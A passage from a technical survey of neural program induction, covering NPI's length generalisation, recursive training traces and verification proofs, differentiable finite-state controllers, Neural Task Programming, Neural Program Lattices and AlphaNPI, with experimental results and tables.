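They also fixed the array length at 20 and varied the number of training examples. NPI began to learn with two examples and sorted almost perfectly with eight. The sequence-to-sequence model needed 64 examples to begin learning and more than 250 to sort well. Counting examples overstates the difference in training data, because a trace contains much more information than a sorted array. Eight traces contain at least 12,480 labelled actions, while 250 sorted arrays contain 5,000 output digits.

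At lengths of 60 and beyond, the pointers swept across the array for the wrong number of steps. Reed and de Freitas inferred that counting was the weak point. The comparisons and swaps look the same in an array of any length, but the sweep gets longer with the array. BUBBLE keeps a single hidden state for the whole sweep, so in a long array this state goes through more updates than it did in training.

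Other work from the same month points to the same cause. In *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015) trained controllers without subprograms to move a reading head over a tape or grid. In one task, the controller had to move right to the end of a sequence, then copy out the symbols in reverse. LSTM controllers trained on sequences of up to ten symbols tended to learn to turn round after at most ten steps, even when training included the correct moves. A network with no memory could not count steps, so it relied on the end marker and handled sequences thousands of steps long.

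In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) reproduced the sorting failure in their own implementation of NPI. They trained it on 100 traces of sorting arrays of at most two numbers. It sorted all test arrays of length 2, but only 6.7% of those of length 3 and none of length 8. They removed the failure by training on traces in which programs call themselves, so the controller doesn't have to maintain a hidden state through a whole sweep.

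### How much comes from the set-up

Addition generalised much further than sorting. Trained on 32 traces for each length from 1 to 20 digits, NPI made no errors adding numbers of up to 3,000 digits, the longest that Reed and de Freitas tried. Cai and colleagues trained their version on 200 traces with at most three digits, and it was correct at every length they tested, up to 5,000 digits.

A good deal of this success was already in the task set-up. For each task, the designers supplied:

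- the algorithm, as a program that generates correct traces;
- the division of that algorithm into subprograms;
- the pointers, their starting positions and the actions that move them;
- an encoder that passes on only the cells under the pointers;
- for sorting, a pointer that counts sweeps and a signal that marks the ends of the array.

ADD1 therefore has to handle only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations of two digits and a possible carry, and the training traces contain at least 6,720 columns. If the digits were random, each combination appeared in training more than 30 times on average. A sum with 3,000 digits would then contain only combinations from training. The hidden state of ADD could still have become unreliable over so many calls, but in this task it did not.

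In response to reviewers, Reed and de Freitas tested how far the layout of the data could explain the result. They built two sequence-to-sequence models that received the digits in a more convenient order, starting with the units. One, s2s-stacked, read both digits of a column at once but wrote the answer only after reading all the columns. The other, s2s-easy, wrote each answer digit as soon as it had read that column.

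| Model | Training examples | Addition results |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sequence-to-sequence | the two numbers in a row | reliable for one or two digits |
| s2s-stacked | far more than NPI | barely beyond 5 digits |
| s2s-easy | 64 per length | correct to just over 2,000 digits |
| NPI | 32 per length | correct to 3,000 digits, the longest test |

With s2s-stacked, the hidden state must hold the whole answer until the end, while with s2s-easy it only has to hold the carry. The theoretical reason this helps, from Kaiser and Sutskever, is that correct sums form a *regular language* when the digits of two binary numbers arrive in aligned pairs, meaning a machine with a fixed number of states can check them at any length. An LSTM has plenty of capacity for that, and with s2s-easy it went from about 5 digits to about 2,000 without traces, pointers or subprograms.

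NPI still did better than s2s-easy with half as many examples, even though it had to learn to move its pointers while s2s-easy received each column in turn. But the traces showed NPI exactly where to move them. Reed and de Freitas concluded that the locality of each computation has a large effect on generalisation.

An independent comparison by Li and colleagues favours NPI when there is less training data. They trained models on sums of 1 to 10 digits and tested them on up to 1,000 digits. NPI with 16 traces per length performed about as well as their own model, which clearly beat s2s-easy even when s2s-easy had 32 examples per length. With one trace per length, NPI failed on sums longer than the 10 digits it had trained on. The result also depended somewhat on the random initial weights, so a single successful run is weak evidence that the method works reliably.

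None of these comparisons separates the value of the subprograms from that of the recorded actions, but a much later experiment does. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers that read one cell of a grid, write a symbol and move. Their traces record what the expert program reads, writes and does, but contain no calls, returns or subprogram names. After training on 250 traces of decimal sums of at most three digits, the controllers added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. Cai and colleagues had reached the same length with the full hierarchy, using almost the same number of traces with the same maximum length.

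Adding long numbers therefore does not require the hierarchy. An external grid and a record of the correct actions on it seem to be enough. The recurrent controllers of Papazov and colleagues also learned multiplication from 10,000 traces with factors of at most five digits, and multiplied decimal numbers of 1,000 digits. The case for subprograms has to rest on other benefits, such as shorter training sequences and the reuse of programs in new tasks.

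Later systems reduced the need for full traces. The model of Li and colleagues learns mostly from plain sequences of actions, and AlphaNPI, from *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019), replaces traces with tests of whether each program produced the intended result.

### One core for three tasks

Reed and de Freitas also wanted one network to run many programs. They trained a single NPI on addition, sorting and the camera task together, and compared it with networks trained on one task each. By their count, the three tasks included 21 subprograms.

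In the camera task, NPI moves the camera in steps of 15 degrees until it has a frontal view of the car from 15 degrees above. The encoder, a small image network, receives the pixels and the target angles but not the camera's current angles, so it must infer the car's orientation from the image. The main program, GOTO, calls one subprogram for horizontal movement and another for vertical movement, and these call others that turn the camera left, right, up or down.

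| Task | One network per task | One network for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 10 digits | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Sorting, 5 numbers | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Camera, cars from the training set | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| Camera, new cars | 88.7% | 89.9% |

The shared network lost three points on addition, gained a little on the camera task, and did nearly as well on new cars as on familiar ones. However, the camera paths had at most four moves. If every path had four moves and errors were independent, 89.5% accuracy would mean that each move was correct about 97% of the time, which would be too low for a long run. Reed and de Freitas acknowledge that it would also be sensible to use a network to recognise the car's orientation, followed by an ordinary shortest-path calculation. They aimed to show that the same core could work with very different inputs.

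They then added a new program, MAX, to the trained network. MAX finds the largest number in an array by calling BUBBLESORT and then a new subprogram, RJMP, which moves the pointers to the right-hand end, where sorting has put the largest number. They froze the core and all existing embeddings and trained only the embeddings for MAX and RJMP. NPI learned MAX perfectly, and its scores on the other three tasks did not change.

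This addresses *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when training on a new task changes their weights. Freezing the core keeps the computations behind the old programs unchanged. An old program might still call a new one by mistake, because each program chooses its next call from the whole memory. Reed and de Freitas suggested either including traces of the old programs in training alongside the new ones, or preventing old programs from calling programs added later.

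A single new program that mostly reuses an old one is weak evidence that a fixed core can run whatever a user adds. Xiao, Liao and Yuan (2018), in *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction*, point out that nobody had defined which programs a fixed core can run. They trained a recursive version of NPI until it ran one set of small programs perfectly, froze the core, and then trained the network on a second set. Once it had learned the new programs to more than 90% accuracy, its accuracy on the old ones was 12.9%. With larger sets of programs, accuracy on the old ones was 6.5%, and it fell further as the network improved on the new set.

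Xiao and colleagues had to train the new keys as well as the new embeddings, because otherwise the network could not learn the second set of programs. At that stage they trained only on the new programs, without the old traces that Reed and de Freitas recommended including. The result shows that freezing the core does not prevent forgetting by itself, but it does not show how well the remedies work when the memory holds hundreds of programs.

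Their own solution reduces the core's work to running four general templates, for a sequence of steps, a condition and two forms of recursion. A separate, fixed mechanism fills in the templates with specific subprograms, so the core chooses among a few options however many programs the memory holds. When they tested this design on a larger set of templates, it first learned half of them with 100% accuracy. With the core frozen, it then learned most of the other half and kept 100% accuracy on the first.

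### Neural Task Programming

*Neural Task Programming* (Xu, Nair and colleagues, 2017) extended the NPI design from grids to physical objects. Its system, NTP, controls a robot arm that sorts objects into containers, stacks blocks or clears a table. An NPI has to train on every program it runs, but many robot tasks differ only in their goal, such as which object goes into which container. NTP therefore takes a demonstration of the task as additional input, either a record of how the objects moved or a video. When a program calls a subprogram, it passes on only the part of the demonstration that shows the subprogram's piece of the task. For example, a program for picking up and placing a block might pass the frames that show the pick to one subprogram and those that show the placement to another.

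NTP differs from NPI in two other ways. Its elementary actions are commands to existing robot software, such as moving the gripper above an object or closing it, so the network does not control the motors. Its core also keeps no hidden state between steps, and chooses each call from the current program, that program's part of the demonstration and the current observation.

In simulated sorting, four types of object could be matched to four containers in 256 ways. Xu and colleagues trained on four of these and tested on the other 252. NTP's success rate stayed above 90% as the number of objects rose from 4 to 40, while that of networks that chose the robot commands directly, without subprograms, fell from about 40% to about 25%. Subprograms and the division of the demonstration seem to matter more here than in long addition, probably because the network has to follow a new goal.

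A version of NTP with a recurrent core lost accuracy faster as the number of objects grew, a milder form of the problem that NPI had with long arrays. It also recovered less well from disturbances. In block stacking, Xu and colleagues simulated a push against the tower with a 25% probability after each block. Success fell from 86.3% to 66.3% for the standard NTP, and from 88.4% to 42.2% for the recurrent version. After a tower falls, a network with no memory of earlier steps can respond to the blocks' current positions, while a recurrent one also carries information about a plan that no longer applies.

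Networks trained entirely in simulation also worked on a real arm, which correctly stacked blocks in 18 of 20 trials and sorted objects in 8 of 10. Both sorting failures were physical, one a failed grasp and the other an error in checking for collisions.

The supervision remained as detailed as in NPI. Xu and colleagues wrote an expert program for each task, and its traces included the correct division of every demonstration at every level. When the network worked from images instead of object positions, success rates fell, and training on 1,000 tasks took ten days on eight graphics processors. *Neural Task Graphs* (2018) criticises the labels and the loss of accuracy with images. Its method trains on demonstrations labelled only with the sequence of actions, and the paper reports success rates more than 25% higher.

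## Recursive traces and proofs for inputs of any length

Cai and colleagues fixed NPI's failure on long arrays without changing the network's design. They rewrote the training traces so that programs call themselves (*recursion*). Networks trained on these traces sorted arrays of every length tested. The researchers also proved that some of the networks give correct answers on inputs of any length.

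### A program that calls itself

A recursive procedure has *base cases*, which it solves directly, and *reduction rules*, which turn every other problem into a smaller one of the same kind. Recursive long addition, for example, adds the rightmost column, then applies itself to the remaining columns, and stops when there are none left.

NPI could already run recursive procedures. Every call starts with a blank hidden state while the caller's hidden state is kept on the call stack, so a program can call another copy of itself. Reed and de Freitas had not considered this possibility. Most other networks of the time had no equivalent because, as Kant explains, a network that only does arithmetic on its input cannot call itself.

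For the sum 96 + 125, the two kinds of trace look like this, leaving out the elementary actions:

```
Non-recursive                   Recursive

ADD                             ADD
    ADD1    right column            ADD1    right column
    LSHIFT                          LSHIFT
    ADD1    middle column           ADD
    LSHIFT                              ADD1    middle column
    ADD1    left column                 LSHIFT
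    LSHIFT                              ADD

ADD1    left column

LSHIFT

ADD     no digits left, returns
```

The network writes the same digits and moves the same pointers in the recursive and non-recursive traces. In the non-recursive trace, ADD makes two calls per column on a single hidden state, so a 5,000-digit sum updates that state about 10,000 times. In the recursive trace, each ADD makes at most three calls, however long the numbers are. Each new ADD starts with a hidden state of zeros, so its behaviour cannot depend on how many columns came before it. It can still read the carry, which is written on the grid.

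Recursion leaves one suspended ADD on the call stack for every column. These programs have nothing left to do, because NPI outputs the stop signal in the same step as a program's last call. The software can therefore discard each caller as soon as it makes that call, a standard technique called *tail recursion optimisation*.

### Partial and full recursion in bubble sort

Besides the repeated sweeps of BUBBLESORT, bubble sort contains two inner loops. BUBBLE repeatedly calls BSTEP, which compares two neighbours, swaps them if necessary and moves the pointers right, and RESET repeatedly calls LSHIFT, which moves them back. Cai and colleagues made one set of traces in which only BUBBLESORT is recursive and another in which BSTEP and LSHIFT are recursive too. For an array of three numbers, a sweep looks like this:

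```
Partly recursive                Fully recursive

BUBBLESORT                      BUBBLESORT
    BUBBLE                          BUBBLE
        BSTEP                           BSTEP
        BSTEP                               BSTEP

BSTEP    end of array, returns
    RESET                           RESET
        LSHIFT                          LSHIFT
        LSHIFT                              LSHIFT

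LSHIFT   start of array, returns
    BUBBLESORT                      BUBBLESORT
        ...                             ...
```

In the partly recursive version, BUBBLE still calls BSTEP n − 1 times for n numbers, all on one hidden state. In the fully recursive version, no program makes more than three calls.

Cai and colleagues trained all three versions on the same 100 arrays of at most two numbers, then tested each on 30 random arrays per length.

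| Training traces | 2 numbers | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 8 numbers | 90 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recursive | 100% | 6.7% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Partly recursive | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully recursive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Partial recursion hardly helped. It sorted 7 of 30 arrays of length 3 (23%), while the non-recursive version sorted 2. About 22% of arrays of three random digits are already in order, so a program that left every array unchanged would probably do as well. The training arrays had only two numbers, so each sweep contained one comparison and BUBBLE never had to call BSTEP a second time. With full recursion, the second comparison is a new call to BSTEP that starts exactly as the first one did.

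### Quicksort and topological sort

The other two tasks are less regular. *Quicksort* picks one number, moves the smaller ones to its left and the larger ones to its right, then sorts each side in the same way. It calls itself twice, so the first call cannot be the program's last step and the caller must stay on the stack. The non-recursive version uses a loop and keeps a list of the ranges it still has to sort. Both versions learned from only four traces, each for an array of five numbers:

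| Array length | Non-recursive | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 73.3% | 100% |
| 20 | 30% | 100% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 70 | 0% | 100% |

*Topological sort* orders the vertices of a graph so that every arrow points from an earlier vertex to a later one, as when scheduling tasks that depend on each other. After training on a single trace from a five-vertex graph, the recursive network solved every test graph with 5 to 70 vertices. The non-recursive network solved 6.7% of new five-vertex graphs and none with eight or more. With six training traces, however, both networks solved every test graph, up to 120 vertices, so on this task recursion mainly reduced the number of examples needed.

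After training on 200 addition traces, the recursive network added 5,000-digit numbers, as the non-recursive one had. Cai and colleagues then trained both on just five one-digit sums, including 8 + 2 and 2 + 3. Only the recursive network could solve longer sums built from them, such as 822 + 233.

### From a test to a proof

Even after these tests, a network may fail on an input nobody tried, as the Neural GPU did when a carry had to travel a long way. No one can test every possible sum, but recursion makes the number of different situations the controller can face finite, so a computer can check them all.

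At each step of a call, the controller receives a *step input*, made up of what the encoder reads, the running program and its arguments. It produces a *step output*, made up of the stop decision, the next program to call and the arguments for that call. Since the hidden state starts at zero, the output depends only on the step inputs received since the call began. Cai and colleagues write i for such a sequence and V for the set of all sequences that can occur when a correct program runs on a valid input. They then have to establish that

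∀ i ∈ V, M(i) ⇓ P(i)

Here P is a correct hand-written program, P(i) is its step output after the sequence i, and M is the trained network. The arrow means that running M on i produces P(i).

If this holds, the network is correct on every valid input. The first call begins with a sequence in V, so the network takes the same action as P. That action changes the environment as it would under P, so the next sequence is also in V. The same argument applies to every later step, however long the run is.

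The set V is finite when the encoder can produce only finitely many observations and every call takes a limited number of steps. In the addition task, an observation consists of four cells, each holding one of ten digits or an end marker, so there are at most 11⁴ = 14,641 possible observations. Each ADD in the recursive version makes at most three calls, so the number of possible sequences is large but finite. In the non-recursive version, longer sums produce longer sequences, so V is infinite. Cai and colleagues therefore could not prove the non-recursive network correct, even though it also passed the 5,000-digit test.

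To build V, the researchers start from every observation that can occur when the main program begins and follow P from there. When P takes an elementary action, they work out which observations can come next. When P calls a subprogram, they use a table that links the observations at the start of that subprogram to the possible observations at its end. Because programs call each other and themselves, the tables depend on one another, so the researchers update them in repeated passes. A set that is too small would leave gaps in the proof, while one that is too large would contain sequences for which P has no defined answer.

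### The proof for addition

The ADD call that handles one column receives one step input before ADD1, a second after ADD1 has written its digit, and a third after LSHIFT has moved the pointers to the next column. CARRY and LSHIFT move pointers one at a time, so the encoder sometimes reads cells from two columns at once, but never from a third. Everything the controller receives during this call therefore depends only on the digits of two neighbouring columns and on whether a carry comes into the first.

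The researchers constructed sums to cover every such case, which came to 20,181 sums. They do not break the number down, but the following count gives the same total:

- Two neighbouring columns can hold 10 × 10 pairs of digits in the right column, with or without a carry coming in, and 10 × 10 pairs in the left column, which makes 20,000 cases.
- A column with nothing to its left can be a one-digit sum, which makes 100 cases.
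- A column with nothing to its left can also be the front of a longer sum. Without a carry, it looks to the controller like a one-digit sum. With a carry, and no leading zeros, there are 9 × 9 = 81 further cases.

A sum can include 1 + 9 in one column to produce a carry into the column on its left. The trained network gave the same trace as P on all 20,181 sums. Each ADD call therefore adds its column correctly and passes the correct carry to the next call, so the network is correct on sums of any length.

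The network had not simply memorised these cases. Its 200 training traces had at most three digits, so they contained at most 400 pairs of neighbouring columns, or 2% of the 20,000 in the verification set.

The other proofs needed far fewer test problems, because their encoders pass on less information.

| Task | Training traces | What the encoder passes on | Test problems that cover V |
|---|---|---|---|
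| Addition | 200, up to 3 digits | four cells of the grid | 20,181 sums |
| Topological sort | 6, with 5 or 7 vertices | two vertex colours, and whether a stack is empty | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4, with 5 numbers | four yes-or-no facts | one array of 10 numbers |
| Bubble sort, changed encoder | 3, with 6 or 7 numbers | four yes-or-no facts | one array of 10 numbers |

A single array can be enough for the proof because the quicksort controller receives only facts about the numbers and pointers, not the numbers themselves. These facts include whether one number is no larger than another and whether a pointer has reached the end of its range. The array 8, 2, 1, 2, 0, 8, 5, 8, 3, 7 produces every sequence of such facts that can occur.

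The bubble sort network in this table is different from the one that learned from 100 arrays of two numbers. The earlier network read the digits, which made V much larger and the test problems harder to construct. For the proof, Cai and colleagues gave the network only the result of each comparison and retrained it on three traces. The new version can also sort any items that have an order, not just single digits. Without recursion, its accuracy fell from 86.7% at length 7, the longest array in its training, to 6.7% at length 8.

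### What the proofs depend on

Perfect generalisation here means perfect agreement with P on the inputs that V covers. If P contains a mistake, a network that passes the check has learned the mistake. If V omits a possible sequence, the proof has a gap. For addition, Cai and colleagues assumed that the two numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros, so their proof does not cover 96 + 125 as written. They note that a slightly larger verification set would remove the leading-zero assumption, and that the equal-length assumption can also be removed. Such cases matter because leading zeros could make a Neural GPU fail.

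The environment must also behave exactly as the proof assumes, as a digit grid in software does. A robot arm that sometimes drops a block violates this assumption, and its failures could lead to observations outside V. Each proof applies to only one set of trained weights, so anyone who retrains the network has to repeat the check.

The method fails when the observations are images or sound. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, too many to check. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave it to future work. This limit would rule out NPI's own camera task. The number of programs can also be a problem. Xiao and colleagues point out that a network meant to run any program might have infinitely many programs to verify.

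Whether a proof is practical can also depend on small design choices. An early version of quicksort generalised just as well in tests, but it had no action for moving one pointer directly to another. It therefore needed extra subprograms and observations, which made V too hard to determine, so Cai and colleagues changed the algorithm to make the proof easier.

The largest human contribution is the recursion. The researchers chose where each program should call itself, and the traces label every call and return. Cai and colleagues argued that neural programs need recursion to generalise, and hoped that later networks would discover it on their own.

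### Learning without labelled calls

Papazov and colleagues, whose small controllers learned long addition without labelled calls, reach similar guarantees without recursion or subprograms. The controllers work on an unlimited grid, and their training traces also leave out the expert program's internal state. The researchers compare this to watching a teacher at a blackboard, where students can see what the teacher writes but not what the teacher is thinking.

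The expert programs are *finite-state machines*. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a table specifies what to write, where to move and which state to enter next for each combination of state and symbol. To learn such a table, Papazov and colleagues designed a simple recurrent network called a *differentiable finite-state transducer*, or DFST:

- Next hidden state: h(t) = A[x] · h(t−1)
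- Scores for the symbol to write: B[x] · h(t−1)
- Scores for the move: C[x] · h(t−1)

Here x is the symbol in the current cell, and A, B and C contain one matrix of weights for each possible symbol. The controller takes the action with the highest score. The matrices can act as a table, for example to compute parity. Let the hidden state (1, 0) mean that the number of ones so far is even, and (0, 1) that it is odd. If A[0] leaves the two numbers alone and A[1] swaps them, then reading 1, 0, 1 takes the hidden state from (1, 0) to (0, 1), leaves it there, and returns it to (1, 0), which is correct for two ones. A DFST whose hidden state has d numbers can reproduce any machine with d states in this way, though training still has to find suitable matrices.

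The experts keep most of what they need on the grid. The binary addition expert takes the last digit of the second number, erases it, carries it left along the row below and adds it to the first number at a marked column. It then moves the marker one column left. If A is the first number and b₀, b₁ and so on are the digits of the second, starting from the right, then after k rounds the grid holds

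C(k) = A + b₀·2⁰ + b₁·2¹ + … + b(k−1)·2^(k−1)

After the last round this is the full sum. The marker records the position, so the controller never has to count.

Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines is slow, taking 50,070,010 steps, but a decimal controller with only 8,227 weights got every step right. It kept a single hidden state for the whole run, so recursion is not essential for generalising to long inputs. The tests used teacher forcing, which does not inflate the score here because a controller passes only if every action is correct.

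Success depended on the training run. The researchers tried nine training schedules for each arithmetic task and also tested numbers made of one repeated digit, because Price and colleagues had found failures on such unusual inputs. The controllers reached the maximum test length with five of the nine schedules for binary addition, three for binary multiplication, five for decimal addition and two for decimal multiplication. All nine binary addition controllers handled random 5,000-digit numbers, so random tests alone would have missed four failures.

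### A controller that runs other programs

In the most ambitious task, the controller has to act as an interpreter. The grid holds the rule table and input of a *Turing machine*, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. The controller has to repeatedly look up the rule that applies and carry it out on the tape. The expert for this task has 15 states and uses three movable bookmarks to jump between the rules and the tape.

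A DFST with 4,335 weights learned this from 75 traces, covering five Turing machines and inputs of at most five symbols. It ran all ten test machines on inputs of 500 symbols without an error. Five of the machines were new, including one that reverses its input and one that copies it. The longest run took 15,316,822 steps. The weights stay the same for every machine, so a user can give the controller a new program by writing it on the grid. NPI, by contrast, has to learn an embedding for each new program.

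### Why short traces are not enough

Papazov and colleagues also showed that short traces cannot guarantee a correct algorithm. They constructed a binary addition controller with 14 states that counts the digits of the first number and stops at the fourth. It takes the same actions as the expert on every sum whose first number has at most three digits, so even a training set with every sum of up to three digits could not distinguish the two. On 1111 + 1, however, it halts before finishing the sum.

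Some of their trained networks, in a variant called the Softmax DFST whose matrices contain probabilities, were large enough to learn this false rule. Yet five of the six larger networks trained on binary addition passed the full 5,000-digit test. Training seems to favour the general rule, though the researchers do not know why. A recursive NPI can keep such a count between columns only in the arguments of its calls, and the check by Cai and colleagues covers those arguments too.

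Testing up to some longer length would not prove correctness on all inputs either. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two controllers and compute an input length such that, if they agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on every input. Such an algorithm could be used to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is impossible. A proof therefore has to use the structure of the particular controller.

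### Extracting a table and proving it correct

The researchers first converted each trained network into a finite-state machine. They ran the network on sample inputs, recorded its hidden states, and grouped states that lay within a set distance of each other. If two states in a group responded to the same symbol with different actions, they halved the distance and started again. If the actions agreed but led to different groups, they merged those groups. The resulting machines had 52 states for decimal addition, compared with the expert's 19, and 182 for decimal multiplication, compared with the expert's 108.

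Softmax DFSTs give the table more directly. Further training with a penalty pushes each probability towards 0 or 1, and the most likely entries then form the table. This worked for binary arithmetic and for running Turing machines, but on the decimal tasks the Softmax DFSTs could not fit even small training sets.

To prove a table correct, the researchers divided the expert's run into phases, such as carrying a digit to the marker or passing a carry to the left, and matched the table's states to each phase. For every symbol that can appear in a phase, they checked that the table and the expert write the same symbol, make the same move and enter matching states. One binary addition table needed 50 such checks, and the decimal multiplication table needed 1,509. A separate argument shows that the phases cover every valid run, and induction over the steps extends the result to runs of any length.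 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs. The researchers verified them and published programs that check the finite part.

Five of these eight proofs are for tables from grouped hidden states, and three are for tables from Softmax DFSTs. The arithmetic proofs cover numbers of any length, including unequal lengths and leading zeros. The proofs for the interpreter task cover every binary Turing machine on every non-empty binary input. One of the two interpreter tables has no rule for starting on a blank cell, so its proof cannot cover the empty input.

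All eight proofs are about the extracted tables, and applying them to the networks requires a further assumption. For the grouped hidden states, the assumption is that no future run would change the table. The evidence for this is stronger for some tasks than for others. The table for the interpreter task stopped changing after 23 of 100 sample runs, but the one for decimal multiplication kept changing until about run 1,870 of 2,000, so it was stable for only about the last 130.

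For Softmax DFSTs, the assumption is that the hidden state always stays close enough to a single state of the table:

μ > ε + 2ρ

Here μ is the smallest margin by which a correct action outscores the next-best action when the hidden state is exact, ε is the largest possible drift in the hidden state, and ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. If the inequality holds throughout every run, the network always chooses the same action as the table. After the extra training, the largest probability in every column was within about 0.0000002 of 1. That makes a large drift less likely but does not bound the drift over a run of unlimited length.

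Cai and colleagues did not need such an assumption because they ran the network itself on every sequence in V. Their traces had to label every call and return to make those sequences short enough to check.

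## Learning programs without full traces: Neural Program Lattices and AlphaNPI

An NPI trace labels both the elementary actions, such as pointer moves and digits written, and the calls and returns that group those actions into subprograms. Li and colleagues point out that the actions are often easy to collect, because software can log a user's clicks and a depth camera can track a person's limbs. The calls and returns exist only in the plan behind the actions, so someone has to annotate them. Their Neural Program Lattice (NPL) is an NPI-style network that trains mostly on flat sequences of actions, without calls and returns.

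### Adding up the possible call structures

Many call structures can produce the same actions. The 21 actions of 96 + 125 can be cut into consecutive groups in 2²⁰ ways, about a million, before anyone decides which program each group belongs to or whether some groups sit inside others. Li and colleagues treat the structure as unknown and train the network to make the recorded actions probable under all structures together:

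L = log Σ p(π), summed over every full trace π that contains exactly the recorded actions.

Here p(π) is the product of the probabilities that the network gives to each choice in π, where a choice is to perform an action (OP), call a subprogram (PUSH) or return (POP). The number of terms grows exponentially with the length of the run, so adding them one by one is infeasible.

*Dynamic programming* makes such sums manageable by merging partial histories that can continue in the same way. Speech recognition software uses it to match a long recording to a short string of words, and there the calculation only has to track how much of the output the network has produced so far. In NPI, the next choice also depends on the running program and on the hidden states in the call stack, so an exact calculation would need a separate stack for every history.

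The lattice is a compromise. At each step t, it groups all histories that have the same call depth l and have performed the same number of actions i. Each group, or node, has a probability y and a single stack, which is the average of its members' stacks weighted by their probabilities. The probabilities follow from those of the previous step:

y(t+1, l, i) = p(POP) · y(t, l+1, i) + p(OP) · p(action i) · y(t, l, i−1) + p(PUSH) · y(t, l−1, i)

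The three terms cover the three ways to arrive at a node, and each p comes from the node that the history is leaving.

Suppose the recorded sequence has only one action, and at every step the network gives probability 0.5 to performing it, 0.3 to calling a subprogram and 0.2 to returning. After two steps, two histories lead to depth 1 with the action done. In one, the main program called a subprogram, which then acted (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). In the other, the main program acted and then called a subprogram (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15). The node's probability is their sum, 0.30, which is exact. The method's approximation is to average the two histories' stacks, which differ because the subprogram has already taken a step in the first history and is about to start in the second. The IPA-GNN merges the states of two branches in a similar way.

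Grouping histories by the number of actions keeps the environment exact, because all histories in a node then have the same grid, the one recorded after that many actions. Grouping by depth lets the training objective count only complete runs, in which every subprogram has returned and the main program returns only at the end.

Flat sequences do not determine the right hierarchy, since infinitely many hierarchies fit the same actions. Li and colleagues therefore include a few full traces to show the network which hierarchy to prefer. They train on these traces alone for a short time, then mix in the flat sequences.

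For long addition, Li and colleagues used 160 examples, 16 of each length from 1 to 10 digits. Ten of these, one per length, were full traces, and the rest were flat sequences. The resulting model matched an NPI trained on 160 full traces, whereas an NPI trained on only ten failed on sums longer than those in its training set, so most of the generalisation came from the flat sequences. For the published scores, they repeatedly drew 25 training runs, kept the run that did best on a set of 10-digit sums, and averaged the results of the kept runs. A typical single run would probably do worse.

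Addition is also a weak test of whether a recovered hierarchy is useful, because Papazov and colleagues later trained controllers that learned addition from recorded actions without any hierarchy. Li and colleagues added a second task, NanoCraft, in which an agent walks around a 6 × 6 grid and places blocks to form a rectangular building of a given size, position, colour and material. Some blocks are already in place, and the agent must step over them. When only part of the training set had full traces, NPL clearly outperformed NPI, which cannot learn from examples without them.

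### A program counter instead of a hidden state

The averaging in the lattice is necessary because an LSTM's hidden state can take infinitely many values. In *Parametrized Hierarchical Procedures for Neural Programming*, Fox, Shin and colleagues (2018) replaced the hidden state with a *program counter*, which starts at 0 when a procedure begins and increases by one at each step. Each procedure consists of two small networks that read the counter and the current observation. One chooses the next action or subprocedure, and the other decides whether to return. The only unknowns at each step of a flat sequence are then the current procedure and its counter value, so a forward and a backward pass over the sequence can sum over all histories exactly. To keep this practical with several levels of procedures, they train one level at a time, starting from the bottom.

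With 3 full traces out of 160, Fox and colleagues' model added 1,000-digit numbers without error, while NPL with 10 full traces was perfect at 500 digits but not at 1,000. In NanoCraft, with 16 full traces out of 64, their model built 96.9% of the buildings correctly, compared with 50.2% for NPL. Much of this advantage comes from their model being simpler. When all 64 traces were full, neither method had any structure to infer, yet their model still scored 100% and NPL 72.4%. The training settings also differed, since Fox and colleagues used all the data in each update and Li and colleagues used one example at a time.

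With fewer than ten full traces, Fox and colleagues had to save copies of the network during training and test them to find one that worked. Flat sequences helped only when the full traces alone already gave decent results, and too many flat sequences could pull the network towards an unintended hierarchy. The model also does not support recursion or arguments. The counter can harm length generalisation, because a network may learn to return after a certain count when the right moment depends only on the observation. Fox and colleagues therefore also tried withholding the counter from the network that decides when to return.

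### Reward without demonstrations

Xiao and colleagues, whose *combinators* reduce the core's work to a few general templates, also tried training without demonstrations. They used *policy gradient*, a form of *reinforcement learning* in which the network samples its own actions and training makes the choices from successful runs more likely. A run of T steps received a reward of 1 − 0.1T if it completed the task and −1 − 0.1T if it did not. A network that starts out acting at random seldom completes a task, so it has few successes to learn from. Plain policy gradient learned the three basic templates, each only a few calls long, in 7 of 100 training runs. Xiao and colleagues raised this to 91 by concentrating training on the templates with the largest errors and by starting with an easier version of each task. With the same help, an ordinary recursive NPI never learned its programs in 100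 runs, because it had to learn more programs and choose among more of them at each step. The successful combinator networks then learned a full sort in 62 of 100 runs. Some learned bubble sort and others selection sort, since no trace specified the algorithm.

### AlphaNPI: tests instead of traces

*Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* presents AlphaNPI, which learns from reward but plans ahead before it acts. Pierrot, Reed, de Freitas and their co-authors combined NPI with the search method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. In place of traces, the user supplies a specification of each program, which has three parts:

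- A *pre-condition* is a test that the environment must pass before the program can start.
- A *post-condition* is a test that the environment must pass when the program ends.
- A *level* determines which programs it can call. Elementary actions have level 0, and a program can call only programs of lower levels or, if the user allows recursion, itself.

The specification for bubble sort looks like this:

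| Program | Level | Purpose | Pre-condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUBBLESORT | 3 | sort the list | both pointers at the left end |
| BUBBLE | 2 | make one pass through the list | both pointers at the left end |
| RESET | 2 | move both pointers to the left end | pointers not at the left end |
| COMPSWAP | 1 | swap two neighbours if the left one is larger | pointers on neighbours or on the same element |
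| LSHIFT, RSHIFT | 1 | move both pointers one place | pointers not already at that end |
| Four pointer moves | 0 | move one pointer one place | pointer not already at that end |
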